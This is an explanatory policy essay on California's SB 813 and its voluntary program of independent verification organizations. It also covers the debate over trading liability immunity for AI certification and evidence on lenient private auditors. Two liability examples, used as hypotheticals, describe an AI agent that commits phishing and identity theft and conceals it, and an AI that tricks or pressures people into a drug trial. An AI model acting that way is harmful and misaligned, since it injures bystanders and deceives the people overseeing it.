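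McNerney removed the presumption on January 5, 2026. The official record gives no reason, but several are likely. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had objected to it, and a coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity had asked him to strike it. Committee staff had argued that immunity would weaken the incentive to be careful, and the bill had stalled. None of these four organizations was on the Assembly's list of opponents in July 2026, which suggests that the liability protection was their main objection, although the coalition had also objected to giving public authority to private bodies.

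Removing the liability protection left developers with little reason to seek a certificate. TechNet, a technology trade association, wrote in January that the bill lacked clear incentives. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, later argued that verified companies would gain a market advantage. That may be true for a startup trying to sell software to a hospital, but it is less convincing for a frontier developer that already has hundreds of millions of users.

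The Senate's final analysis of the bill could mislead a hurried reader because it reprints the 2025 cost estimate, which mentions the presumption that McNerney had removed months earlier.

### The commission that the Senate approved

The Senate passed the January text 31–7 on January 27, 2026, with two senators not voting. The bill renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs, and transferred the job of choosing them from the attorney general to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. Business groups had complained that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise.

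The governor would have appointed six of the commission's eight members, including people who understood frontier AI, worker representatives and people from universities. The attorney general and the state's director of emergency services, or their designees, would have held the other two seats. Members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them except through funds, and they could not take a job with an IVO for a year after leaving the commission.

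An applicant's plan now had to include a proposed definition of acceptable risk, measurable indicators and a target for each indicator. An IVO might have proposed that a model refuse at least 99% of requests for help with phishing. It would have certified models that met its requirements and withdrawn certification from those that stopped meeting them. The commission could revoke an IVO's designation if a product the IVO had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to check for.

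Most of Ball's structure survived in this version, but developers would have gone through all of it without getting any legal protection in return.

### Two tiers of standards and AB 1405

In June 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill again so that the state itself would publish the standards. A seven-member commission inside the new Business and Consumer Services Agency would have developed minimum standards for testing whether an AI system met the requirements of California law, and advanced standards for testing whether it went well beyond them. Ordinary auditors could have applied the minimum standards, while IVOs, which Assembly staff described as "super-auditors", would have specialized in the advanced ones. Both the standards and the audits would have been voluntary.

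He also made SB 813 take effect only if AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (D-Orinda), became law. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have let AI auditors enroll with the state, created a central place to look them up and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. In 2026 the two legislators announced that her bill would provide the registry of auditors and his would provide the standards.

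Legislators tried to increase the supply of auditors because California had repeatedly failed to require audits. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee listed several bills that had contained an audit requirement at some stage, including SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. In each case, legislators had removed the requirement, the governor had vetoed the bill, or the bill was still pending. In a letter against AB 1405, business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said nobody had set standards for auditors' conduct. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. If the staff were right, a law that only creates those rules could make it easier to require audits later. But business groups may have raised the shortage of auditors because they did not want audits, in which case they will object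 for other reasons once there are enough auditors.

The commission also drew objections. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Assembly Appropriations staff expected ongoing costs, probably in the tens of millions of dollars. The California Department of Technology, which has duties under SB 53, warned that two state bodies might give conflicting recommendations about the same frontier models.

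Amendments in August abolished the commission and the two tiers, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, which already contains the Department of Technology. The agency would no longer write standards for AI systems, but would identify existing ones and decide who was qualified to be an IVO. The record contains no explanation for these changes, but they addressed most of the complaints about cost, expertise and overlap.

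The August amendments also removed the condition about AB 1405, so SB 813 can now take effect with or without that bill. On July 1, AB 1405 was on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision.

### Sponsors, opponents and votes

In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside organization that promotes it, while its author is the legislator who introduces it. Fathom, where Ball had been a fellow, sponsored SB 813 from 2025 onward. The Judiciary Committee's staff described Fathom as hoping to become an MRO itself, and so to hold one of the licenses the bill would create. Fathom told them that perhaps only a handful of organizations had the necessary expertise and that it was one of them. Its arguments for the bill may still be sound despite this interest.

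The Senate's last analysis lists McNerney as the source of the bill and Fathom only as a supporter. The Assembly's analysis of the same final text still lists Fathom as the sponsor. The Senate may have changed how it listed Fathom because so little of Fathom's original proposal was left.

Besides Fathom, the bill's first supporters were 21 individuals, including academics and civil society experts in AI. Consumer Attorneys of California opposed it, objecting that certified companies would escape responsibility for negligence. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, saying that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague and that industry would have too little say in the private bodies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was also listed as an opponent by January 2026.

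The summer version gained the support of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body that had recommended a central council to oversee state government's use of AI. The AI safety group Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney let the legislature appoint two of the seven. The Senate's final analysis lists only Anthropic, Encode and Fathom in support and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, in opposition.

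Anthropic's letter distinguishes ordinary AI audits from the work of an IVO, which people often confuse. An ordinary audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO has the expertise to test an advanced model itself and estimate whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, which Anthropic compared to checking a developer's homework. Anthropic called the bill a "simple but important step" and said there was more to do before the law required developers to have safeguards that outside experts evaluate.

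On August 30, 2026, the Assembly passed the bill 67–6, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0. The Senate has 40 members, so at least four of the seven senators who had voted against the bill in January apparently voted for it in August. By then the bill imposed no duties on AI companies and no longer required an expensive new commission, so opponents had much less to object to. It became Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026.

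### What the enacted law requires

The enacted text, which the bill-tracking service GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, adds five short sections to the state's Government Code. Nearly all of the duties in them fall on the Government Operations Agency, and a few fall on IVOs. By January 1, 2028, the agency must:

- decide what an applicant must submit, including its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use;
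- write criteria for deciding which AI auditors qualify as IVOs;
- write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation;
- publish the requirements and criteria online, with a notice that the state is not endorsing any AI system.

It must then review the requirements regularly. Where feasible, it must align them with existing professional audit standards and accept reports that companies have already prepared for similar purposes.

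When an organization applies to become an IVO, the agency must consider whether it can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may not depend on those companies for its operations or management, and they may not control its conclusions.

**Payment.** An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result in any way, including its size. For example, it could charge a developer $300,000 for an assessment but could not agree to a $50,000 bonus for a favorable one. This rule was a late compromise. The August 24 text defined an IVO as having no financial dependence on the company it assesses, and an amendment two days later removed the word "financial" and allowed IVOs to charge fees. Under the final rule, an IVO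 could earn most of its income from one developer, which would give it a reason to be lenient even if no single fee depended on the outcome. The agency could still treat that as a conflict of interest, because the criteria must cover financial relationships that affect an IVO's judgment.

The procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Harm caused by a product the IVO assessed was a separate ground in 2025 and in the January 2026 text, but it no longer is. The agency could still act if the harm showed that the IVO was incompetent. But Ball's main deterrent against choosing a lenient IVO is gone, because developers have no legal protection to lose when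 the state shuts that IVO down.

**Consultation.** The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives industry the role that the Chamber wanted in 2025, although the agency makes the final decisions.

**Annual reports.** Starting no sooner than a year after its designation, each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature. It must summarize its standards and methods and describe changes to the information in its application and to any governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years. These reports will mostly cover the IVO itself, whereas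 the 2025 text would also have required totals of certification results, information about what AI models could do, and an account of whether developers had fixed the problems that auditors found.

No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before it develops, deploys or operates an AI system in California.

The law requires designated IVOs to produce an annual report and keep the related records, but it specifies no other work for them and no longer requires them to issue certificates. The 2028 deadline covers only the rules and criteria, so the agency doesn't have to designate any IVO by a particular date. An earlier version would have let the state charge applicants fees to cover its costs, but the enacted law provides for neither fees nor an appropriation.

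The definition of an IVO may cause trouble. An IVO has to be an AI auditor, defined as someone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Yet under a later clause, an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. The definition could exclude a small laboratory that only tests whether models can help build weapons, which is the kind of organization Anthropic seems to have had in mind. The agency will probably have to resolve this in its criteria. The word "register" is left over from earlier drafts, since the final law otherwise refers to designation.

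The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law voluntary and the first of its kind in the country. The second claim is fair if it refers to a state program for designating AI verifiers, but Illinois enacted a law earlier in 2026 requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. McNerney also credits SB 813 with carrying out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert group, third-party evaluation. More accurately, the law prepares for such evaluation, because companies can still decline it.

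SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, which leaves the agency a year to finish its rules. If the agency designates the first IVOs as soon as the rules are due, their first annual reports will arrive in early 2029 at the earliest.

### What an audit would mean in a lawsuit

Only one sentence of the law directly affects lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

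Suppose an IVO audits a developer's safeguards against fraud in March 2029, follows an identified standard and finds them adequate. In September, a customer uses the model to empty the savings accounts of 200 people, who sue the developer for negligence. Under the bill's March 2025 text, a certificate would have ended the case unless the developer had acted intentionally. Under the May 2025 text, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care until the victims produced evidence to the contrary.

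Under the enacted law, the developer can offer the audit as evidence that it was careful. The victims can reply that the auditor examined the developer's procedures but didn't test the model, or that the developer changed the model in July. The jury weighs the audit and may still find the developer negligent.

An audit can also give the victims strong evidence of carelessness if, for example, the auditor warned that criminals could easily get around the model's fraud filter and the developer did nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a developer not to commission an audit unless it is ready to fix whatever the auditor finds.

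A developer that skips the audit faces a smaller risk. The law does not make anyone liable solely for failing to comply with a standard, but victims could still argue that careful competitors had hired auditors. The Business Software Alliance objected to the clause partly for this reason, fearing that voluntary audits would become expected in practice. It also complained that the bill left "identified standards" undefined. That complaint has some merit, because the law requires the agency to identify standards but does not clearly require it to publish a list of them, and until it does, a developer may not know which audits count.

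The clause probably changes less than the Alliance feared. Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts deciding whether a company acted reasonably can already consider whether it followed industry standards. Under Ball's proposal, developers would have joined a private regulator to avoid the uncertainty of a jury trial, but SB 813 would barely reduce that uncertainty.

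## Is protection from lawsuits a fair price for certification?

California removed the liability shield from SB 813, but other states or Congress could still adopt the bargain Dean Ball proposed. Under it, a certified developer would not have to pay damages when its ordinary negligence helped a customer hurt someone else. Whether this is fair to victims depends mostly on how much they could have recovered from the developer in court and how much harm certification would prevent.

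### Ball's case against suing over misuse

Ball thinks frontier AI developers should be treated like phone companies, which do not compensate victims of telephone fraud, and power companies, which are not sued when criminals use their electricity. He expects frontier AI to become a platform technology on which nearly all other activity depends, and he argues that no company could pay for every misuse of such a technology. He would still hold developers responsible for their own failures, just as a utility may have to pay if a power line it neglected starts a fire.

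To show why foreseeability would not limit lawsuits against a company that sells intelligence, Ball imagines a world with American tort law whose people have the minds of apes. Someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. Ball says the business would not last long if the seller were liable for everything that anyone ever did with intelligence.

Ball also points to SB 222, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener, which would let people sue fossil fuel companies over the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires on the theory that their products caused climate change, which caused the fires. He worries that a long enough chain of causes can connect almost any harm to whoever supplies a basic technology.

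Ball also objects that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup sold mainly to Westerners, ran on models from Alibaba and from the American developer Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the injury. He expects courts to hold developers of open-weight models liable however careful they were, because a plaintiff could always argue that a closed model would have allowed stronger safeguards.

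Judges and juries without expertise in AI would write the first rules, in whichever cases reached them first. Ball thinks one bad ruling could set American developers back by well over a month, and he believes every month counts in the competition with China.

Ball cites the history of product liability as a warning. American courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the 1960s, and by the 1980s vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day care providers were struggling to find or afford insurance. Many states later capped some kinds of damages and required better scientific evidence, and Ball thinks the system became more predictable. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that influential guidance for judges in the late 1990s also moved design defect claims back toward something like negligence. The episode supports Ball's fear of a liability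 panic, but it also suggests that legislators and courts can fix a bad liability rule, though slowly.

Ball's last complaint is that tort cases waste money. He writes that, by most estimates, only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. In the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines, an estimated 85% reaches the victims.

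He calls it unjust to leave police and taxpayers to deal alone with a wave of AI-enabled crime, and he says any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the cost. Under his plan, they would do so by meeting a private body's standards.

### Are AI developers like phone companies?

Ball notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. He takes this as evidence that Americans prefer to handle the misuse of basic technologies through statutes and regulators. A critic could answer that AI developers would get the immunity of a phone company without being regulated like one. Under Ball's plan the private body would be the regulator, so the strength of this objection depends on that body's standards.

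Regulation may not be the main reason phone and electricity companies are protected from lawsuits over their customers' crimes. Most regulation of these companies concerns prices, reliability and access, and does little to prevent such crimes. A better explanation is that the companies normally have to serve everyone and have little idea what a customer is doing with the service. AI developers that run their own models can see each request, and they train the models to refuse harmful ones. Ball's list of precautions for developers includes monitoring use for illicit requests. In this respect a developer resembles a bank, which can't stop all fraud but has to watch for it. The phone company comparison works better for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor use after release, although they chose to give up that control.

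Another problem with the comparison is that if AI misuse really were like telephone fraud, every developer should have the shield, certified or not. Ball offers it only in exchange for certification, which makes sense only if the public would be giving up something of value by granting it.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who wants liability to be the main instrument of AI policy, agrees with part of Ball's argument. In an interview recorded in July 2025 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he said a developer should not have to pay merely because a useful model makes everyone more capable, including criminals. Much of the benefit from such a model goes to people who never pay the developer, so heavy liability could do more harm than good. Weil helped draft liability bills in New York and Rhode Island, and both leave existing law on misuse unchanged.

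But Weil also said that a developer that omits a reasonable safeguard should clearly be liable for the misuse that follows. This is where he and Ball disagree on misuse, because Ball would excuse a certified developer from paying in that case if it was guilty only of ordinary negligence.

Weil described the Hand formula, a rough test for whether a safeguard was reasonable. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have avoided, counting both the size of the harm and its probability. If a fraud filter costs $3 million a year and would prevent an expected $4 million of fraud, leaving it out would be careless. Courts rarely have figures this precise, but the test weakens Ball's story about the spring. A jury would only have to decide whether a particular safeguard against a known kind of fraud was worth its cost, rather than which uses of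 intelligence are foreseeable. Juries might decide this inconsistently, so Ball's complaint about unpredictability still applies.

### Weil's case for liability

Weil's main concern in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) is bystanders. He points out that customers who dislike an unsafe product can switch to another, while people who never bought it have no such influence. The developer and its customers get the benefits, but strangers bear much of the harm.

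*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes making developers pay after their systems cause harm, so that the expectation of paying influences them beforehand. Courts can often trace a harm to a particular system once it has happened. Weil explains that the tax economists often recommend in such cases would not work here because nobody can measure how much each decision by a developer adds to the risk.

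One advantage of liability is that legislators don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, because what developers pay will depend on how much harm it actually causes. A private certifier, by contrast, has to decide in advance which dangers deserve attention.

Liability also gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the original SB 813, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), predicted that immunity would weaken this incentive and produce a "check-the-box" approach to safety, because a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required. Businesses that used certified products would even have a reason not to investigate them, because the businesses would lose immunity only if they caused harm intentionally.

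Weil's own view of negligence weakens this objection. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, he says, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He expects courts to ask AI developers similarly narrow questions, mainly whether they used well-established safety practices. If so, negligence law also sets only a minimum standard, and victims would lose less by giving up negligence claims than the committee's staff feared.

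This is partly why Weil wants strict liability for AI systems that do harmful things their users did not intend. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user is innocent, and under current Rhode Island law the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take some specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Weil's Rhode Island bill would make the developer liable if a person who did the same thing would be, provided that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. The safe harbor in Ball's paper would not block this lawsuit because nobody misused the model, but a certificate under the original SB 813 would have blocked it.

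Some people who favor liability don't want it to be strict. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence suits general-purpose models better than the alternatives because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. In a Lawfare article, he, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung give tort law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role" and prefer administrative regulation if lawmakers have to choose between them. Weil wrote his 2024 essay in reply. He thinks regulators are worse placed than developers to find the best precautions, and that some regulations would be too strict and others too lax.

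#### A shield for harm to users only

Weil called SB 813 as introduced "net negative", mainly because its shield would also have blocked lawsuits by people who never used the product. For example, buyers of self-driving cars might prefer a car that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. They would have little reason to pick a certifier that required protection for pedestrians, and an injured pedestrian could not sue the developer. Weil would be more inclined to support a shield that covered only harm to users, who can at least choose a product whose certifier they trust.

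Weil's proposal is less of a compromise with Ball than it sounds, because the two shields hardly overlap. Ball's covers misuse by customers, which mostly harms other people. Weil's would cover cases such as a chatbot harming the person talking to it. He thinks most of the lawsuits developers worry about are of this kind, so his shield might still attract developers to certification, but it would not solve the problem Ball set out to solve.

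Weil also doubts that licensing private certifiers makes sense unless safety is hard but not impossible to measure. If the government could measure it easily, it could enforce a limit directly, as it does with pollution from power plants. If nobody could measure it, the government could not tell a good certifier from a bad one. Weil sees no strong evidence that AI falls between these extremes.

#### Harms too large to pay for

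Weil acknowledges that tort law is a weak deterrent for the largest disasters. A company that causes a trillion-dollar catastrophe will go bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay for. He proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. He would therefore award each participant another $20 million.

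*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and would give developers only a vague signal about what to fix. The paper instead recommends a government insurance program with prices based on risk. Weil accepts that courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm, but says legislatures could change the rules.

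His method also depends on near misses being common enough. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if insurers could cover at most $1 trillion, near misses would have to be ten times as likely as a $10 trillion catastrophe for a developer to bear the catastrophe's full risk. A broad liability shield would make this harder by keeping some near misses out of court. A legislature that wanted punitive damages of this kind could not also give certified developers full immunity for misuse.

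### An illustrative calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that criminals will use a developer's model to cause $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $40 million a year. If courts would make the developer pay for 25% of that harm, protection from lawsuits saves it an average of $10 million a year. If courts would make it pay for only 5%, the protection saves it an average of $2 million a year.

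Now suppose certification prevents a quarter of the harm, reducing the expected total to $30 million, and the certified developer pays no damages. Under the table's assumptions, courts would make an uncertified developer pay for 25% of the harm.

| Developer | Expected harm | Damages that reach victims | Loss that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified, if victims receive all the damages | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million |
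| Uncertified, if victims receive half | $40 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| Certified, with full immunity | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |

If victims receive everything the courts award, they lose $30 million on average with or without certification. If only about half of the money reaches them, as Ball estimates, certification reduces their average loss from $35 million to $30 million. In both cases the developer saves $10 million, minus the cost of certification.

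In general, victims gain if the share of harm that certification prevents exceeds the share that courts would shift to the developer times the fraction of damages that reaches victims. Here, certification has to prevent more than 12.5% of the harm (25% × ½). If courts would shift only 5%, it would have to prevent more than 2.5%.

Suppose certification costs the developer $4 million a year in fees, tests and delays. It will join only if it would otherwise expect to pay more than that in damages, which means that courts must shift more than 10% of the $40 million. Victims gain as long as courts would shift less than 50%, so both sides benefit between 10% and 50%. Below that range, the developer would refuse the deal even though victims would have little to lose from it. Above it, the developer would gladly accept, but the victims would be worse off.

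The least certain number in this example is the quarter of harm that certification is assumed to prevent. It has to be the net effect, after subtracting any harm that results when the developer drops precautions because it no longer fears lawsuits. If the standards prevent 20% of the harm and new carelessness adds back 10%, the net reduction is 10%, below the 12.5% that victims need. Nobody knows the real figure, because no state has yet granted immunity in exchange for certification.

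Averages also don't show what happens to victims in a disaster. If certification cuts the yearly chance of the $2 billion attack from 2% to 1.5%, the attack happens about once in 67 years instead of once in 50. But when it does happen, a certified developer's victims receive nothing from the developer, while an uncertified developer's victims would receive about $250 million, or half of a $500 million award. Ball's optional damage threshold would let the certified developer's victims sue, since the damage is well above the $500 million he suggests. The shield would then not protect the developer in this example, though it would still cover smaller harms.

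### Does the bargain depend on bad courts?

Ball's scheme attracts developers only while they fear unpredictable courts, as the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht pointed out in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. In his notes on Ball's paper, Leicht quotes Ball as saying that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random lawsuits. Leicht replies that the scheme still leaves every company or new technology outside it exposed to those lawsuits. He also thinks that, without a shield to relieve the pressure, politicians might eventually reform liability for everyone.

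If negligence law became clear enough for careful developers to ignore the certifiers, that might not matter much, because certification is meant to make developers careful. Under strict liability, though, a developer that knew the rules perfectly would still expect to pay whenever its model did harm, so a certificate could be valuable even in a predictable legal system. Weil said he had discussed something like this with SB 813's supporters, and they were somewhat open to strict liability for uncertified companies. As far as he knew, it never got into the bill. He thought he might support that version if the shield were also limited to harm to users. That version would answer much of Leicht's argument, but developers who now face only negligence claims would probably fight it.

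In his paper, Ball expects AI companies to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to large customers, especially in regulated industries. He thinks a government-backed certificate could matter more to these companies than a fine. If he is right, developers might seek certification even if liability law improved. California will provide some evidence after 2028, because its independent verification organizations will not be able to offer legal protection.

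Leicht's other main concern is a developer that believes it is about to transform the world. Such a company might expect to become so rich and powerful that a lawsuit would hardly matter, so it could turn down the certificate and release the model anyway. Leicht compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when private rating agencies came under close scrutiny only after the harm was done.

This problem affects Weil's proposal at least as much as Ball's, since both rely on developers' fear of having to pay later. To address it, Weil would require developers, before they deploy a model, to buy liability insurance that covers the harm it could plausibly cause. An insurer does not share the developer's excitement and can refuse to sell the policy. In the interview he also proposed a regulator that could ask a court to stop a project if liability and insurance were not enough. Under Ball's plan,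 a private certifier could withdraw a certificate but not stop a release.

Leicht would keep a government team with the power to intervene before deployment, and he worries that private oversight would give politicians less reason to fund one. He also expects developers to claim that their security secrets are too sensitive to share with a private body, an excuse that would be less convincing to the government. A few favored companies might then escape the system while everyone else complied.

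### Earlier safe harbors

In April 2025, Weil and his colleague Mackenzie Arnold commented on the draft report of California's expert group. They support transparency rules and outside evaluations but think these do not justify removing tort law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call it historically unusual to grant immunity in return for such light measures. They add that liability insurance loses its purpose if nobody can be liable. However, they see a case for limiting liability where injuries are common even when everyone is careful, as in health care.

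Liability waivers are not unusual. Hyperdimensional mentions those for Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell phone towers. But vaccines and rocket launches also need a federal agency's approval, which is much more than a yearly visit from an auditor the company chooses. These examples therefore do little to refute Weil and Arnold.

State cybersecurity laws are a closer match because the immediate wrongdoer in a data breach, as in AI misuse, is usually a criminal, and the company's fault lies in having made the crime easier. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company that suffers a breach a defense against some tort claims if it followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Several other states have since adopted similar laws.

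Under Ohio's law, unlike Ball's plan, a company doesn't get a certificate in advance. After somebody sues, it has to convince the court that its security program met the framework, so a judge or jury still examines what it did. Ohio could also rely on mature security standards, which frontier AI does not have. The law's effect is hard to measure because companies don't register with the state to use the defense, so there is no list of those it led to improve their security. Many also had other reasons to follow the same frameworks.

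The Lawfare article suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as another possible model for AI. The act limited how much nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident and required them to buy insurance up to that limit. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI, so developers should bear the risk of the largest disasters themselves.

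Price-Anderson and the vaccine program nevertheless both keep a source of money for victims, which Ball's plan lacks. Ball could add a compensation fund. In the example above, victims of an uncertified developer would receive an average of $5 million a year from the courts. A fund that delivered 85% of its money to victims, as the vaccine program reportedly does, would need about $5.9 million a year to match that. The certified developer would pay this instead of $10 million in damages, so it would still save about $4.1 million a year before the cost of certification. Victims would also benefit fully from any reduction in harm that certification brought. A single developer's contributions would not cover a $2 billion attack in the year it happened, so the fund would need many members or an insurer.

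## Do competing private overseers keep standards up?

Dean Ball expects competition to make private overseers cheaper and better at their work, and he relies on the threat of losing a license to keep them strict. Competition alone does not make overseers strict. Studies have found that overseers often went easy on companies that chose and paid them. In the one experiment that changed who chose and paid the overseers, they became much more honest.

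### How a lenient overseer wins business

Suppose three private bodies can certify frontier developers, and every certificate brings the same protection from lawsuits. Body X requires a month of adversarial testing before each major release, and body Y requires a week. A developer in a close race saves three weeks by going to Y and gives up no legal protection. Once two or three developers have done this, X has lost much of its income. It can shorten its tests or lay off testers, and either choice makes it a weaker overseer. Body Z, having seen this, also settles on a week. Standards can fall this way without anyone taking a bribe, and even if everyone at X still thinks a month was right.

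The public might not notice for years. Most releases would cause no disaster even without good tests, so after five years without a disaster, X and Y would have the same record.

Reputation could keep standards from falling if enough customers preferred developers with strict certifiers, but giving every certificate the same legal shield removes one reason to pay for a better one. Mueller and Yoo, who favor voluntary standards, also list possible races to the bottom among the drawbacks of their approach. Unlike a certified company, though, a company that adopts a lax voluntary standard gets no immunity for it.

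### Paying regulators in a game model

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed, in which every AI company must use a licensed private regulator. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies and uses evolutionary game theory, which assumes that players mostly copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new.

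The regulator moves first. It can invest in good tests, which in the main example give it a 60% chance of catching a company that neglects safety, or save the money and catch nobody. The companies see its choice and then decide how to behave. Some always develop safely, some always cut corners, and others develop safely only if the regulator has invested.

In this model, companies race in pairs for a prize worth 100, and safety measures cost 1. A company that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Without a good regulator, two safe companies can each expect to earn 49, while two careless companies can each expect 30. A safe company with a careless rival loses the race and ends up with −1. So if each company expects the other to cut corners, both will, even though each would earn more if both were safe.

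A good regulator changes this by slowing any careless company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. A safe company with a careless rival can now expect 39, compared with at most about 25 if it also cut corners.

The harder problem is getting regulators to invest in good tests, which cost more than companies will pay for them. A flat government payment doesn't help if the government can't tell good regulators from bad ones, since the bad ones collect it too. Bova and colleagues therefore compared two other rules. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator for catching careless companies. Under a "vigilant incentive", it pays every regulator and takes the money back from any that let a careless company through. The table gives the regulator's profit under each rule if the payment is 1.2 and good tests cost 1.

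| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails in every row. A bounty above about 1.67 would make good tests profitable if all companies were careless, but companies that watch the regulator become careful as soon as it invests in those tests, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. In the model, regulators learn to stop investing and companies go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues write that the remaining regulators give only "a false impression of safety."

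The vigilant rule works in the last row, where a regulator earns 0.2 by running good tests and nothing by running none. In general, the payment has to exceed the extra cost of good tests divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is the chance that a bad regulator catches a careless company anyway. If bad regulators catch no careless companies, the payment must be more than 1. If they catch half, it must be more than 1.33, because bad regulators will more often keep money they didn't earn.

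Even then, some regulators stay bad. If companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by doing nothing (first row), so regulators become complacent and careless companies return. Larger payments would keep more regulators vigilant, but would also keep regulators strict when the danger was small and society would gain more from speed.

These results support Hadfield and Clark's version of private oversight better than Ball's. In the model, participation is compulsory, the government pays the regulators, and each company is matched with a regulator, so companies can't shop around for a lenient one. Regulators are bad in the model only because good tests are expensive. If bad regulators also attracted more clients, the vigilant payment would presumably have to be even larger.

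The rule also requires the government to find out when a regulator has missed something. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and say a regulatory market needs a government body that monitors AI companies itself. In related models, the public does some of this monitoring. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports an earlier finding that developers in such a model became safe only if users based their trust on how effective the regulators were. Its own model adds journalists and other commentators who can investigate for users. In one version of the game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users can see a regulator's reputation before they decide. This might help with consumer chatbots but would do little for bystanders.

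### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. An audit scheme set up by a court in the 1990s required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly picked 233 of 473 plants for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. For the 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent other technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for readings that matched the repeats.

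Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors made up or adjusted the numbers. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

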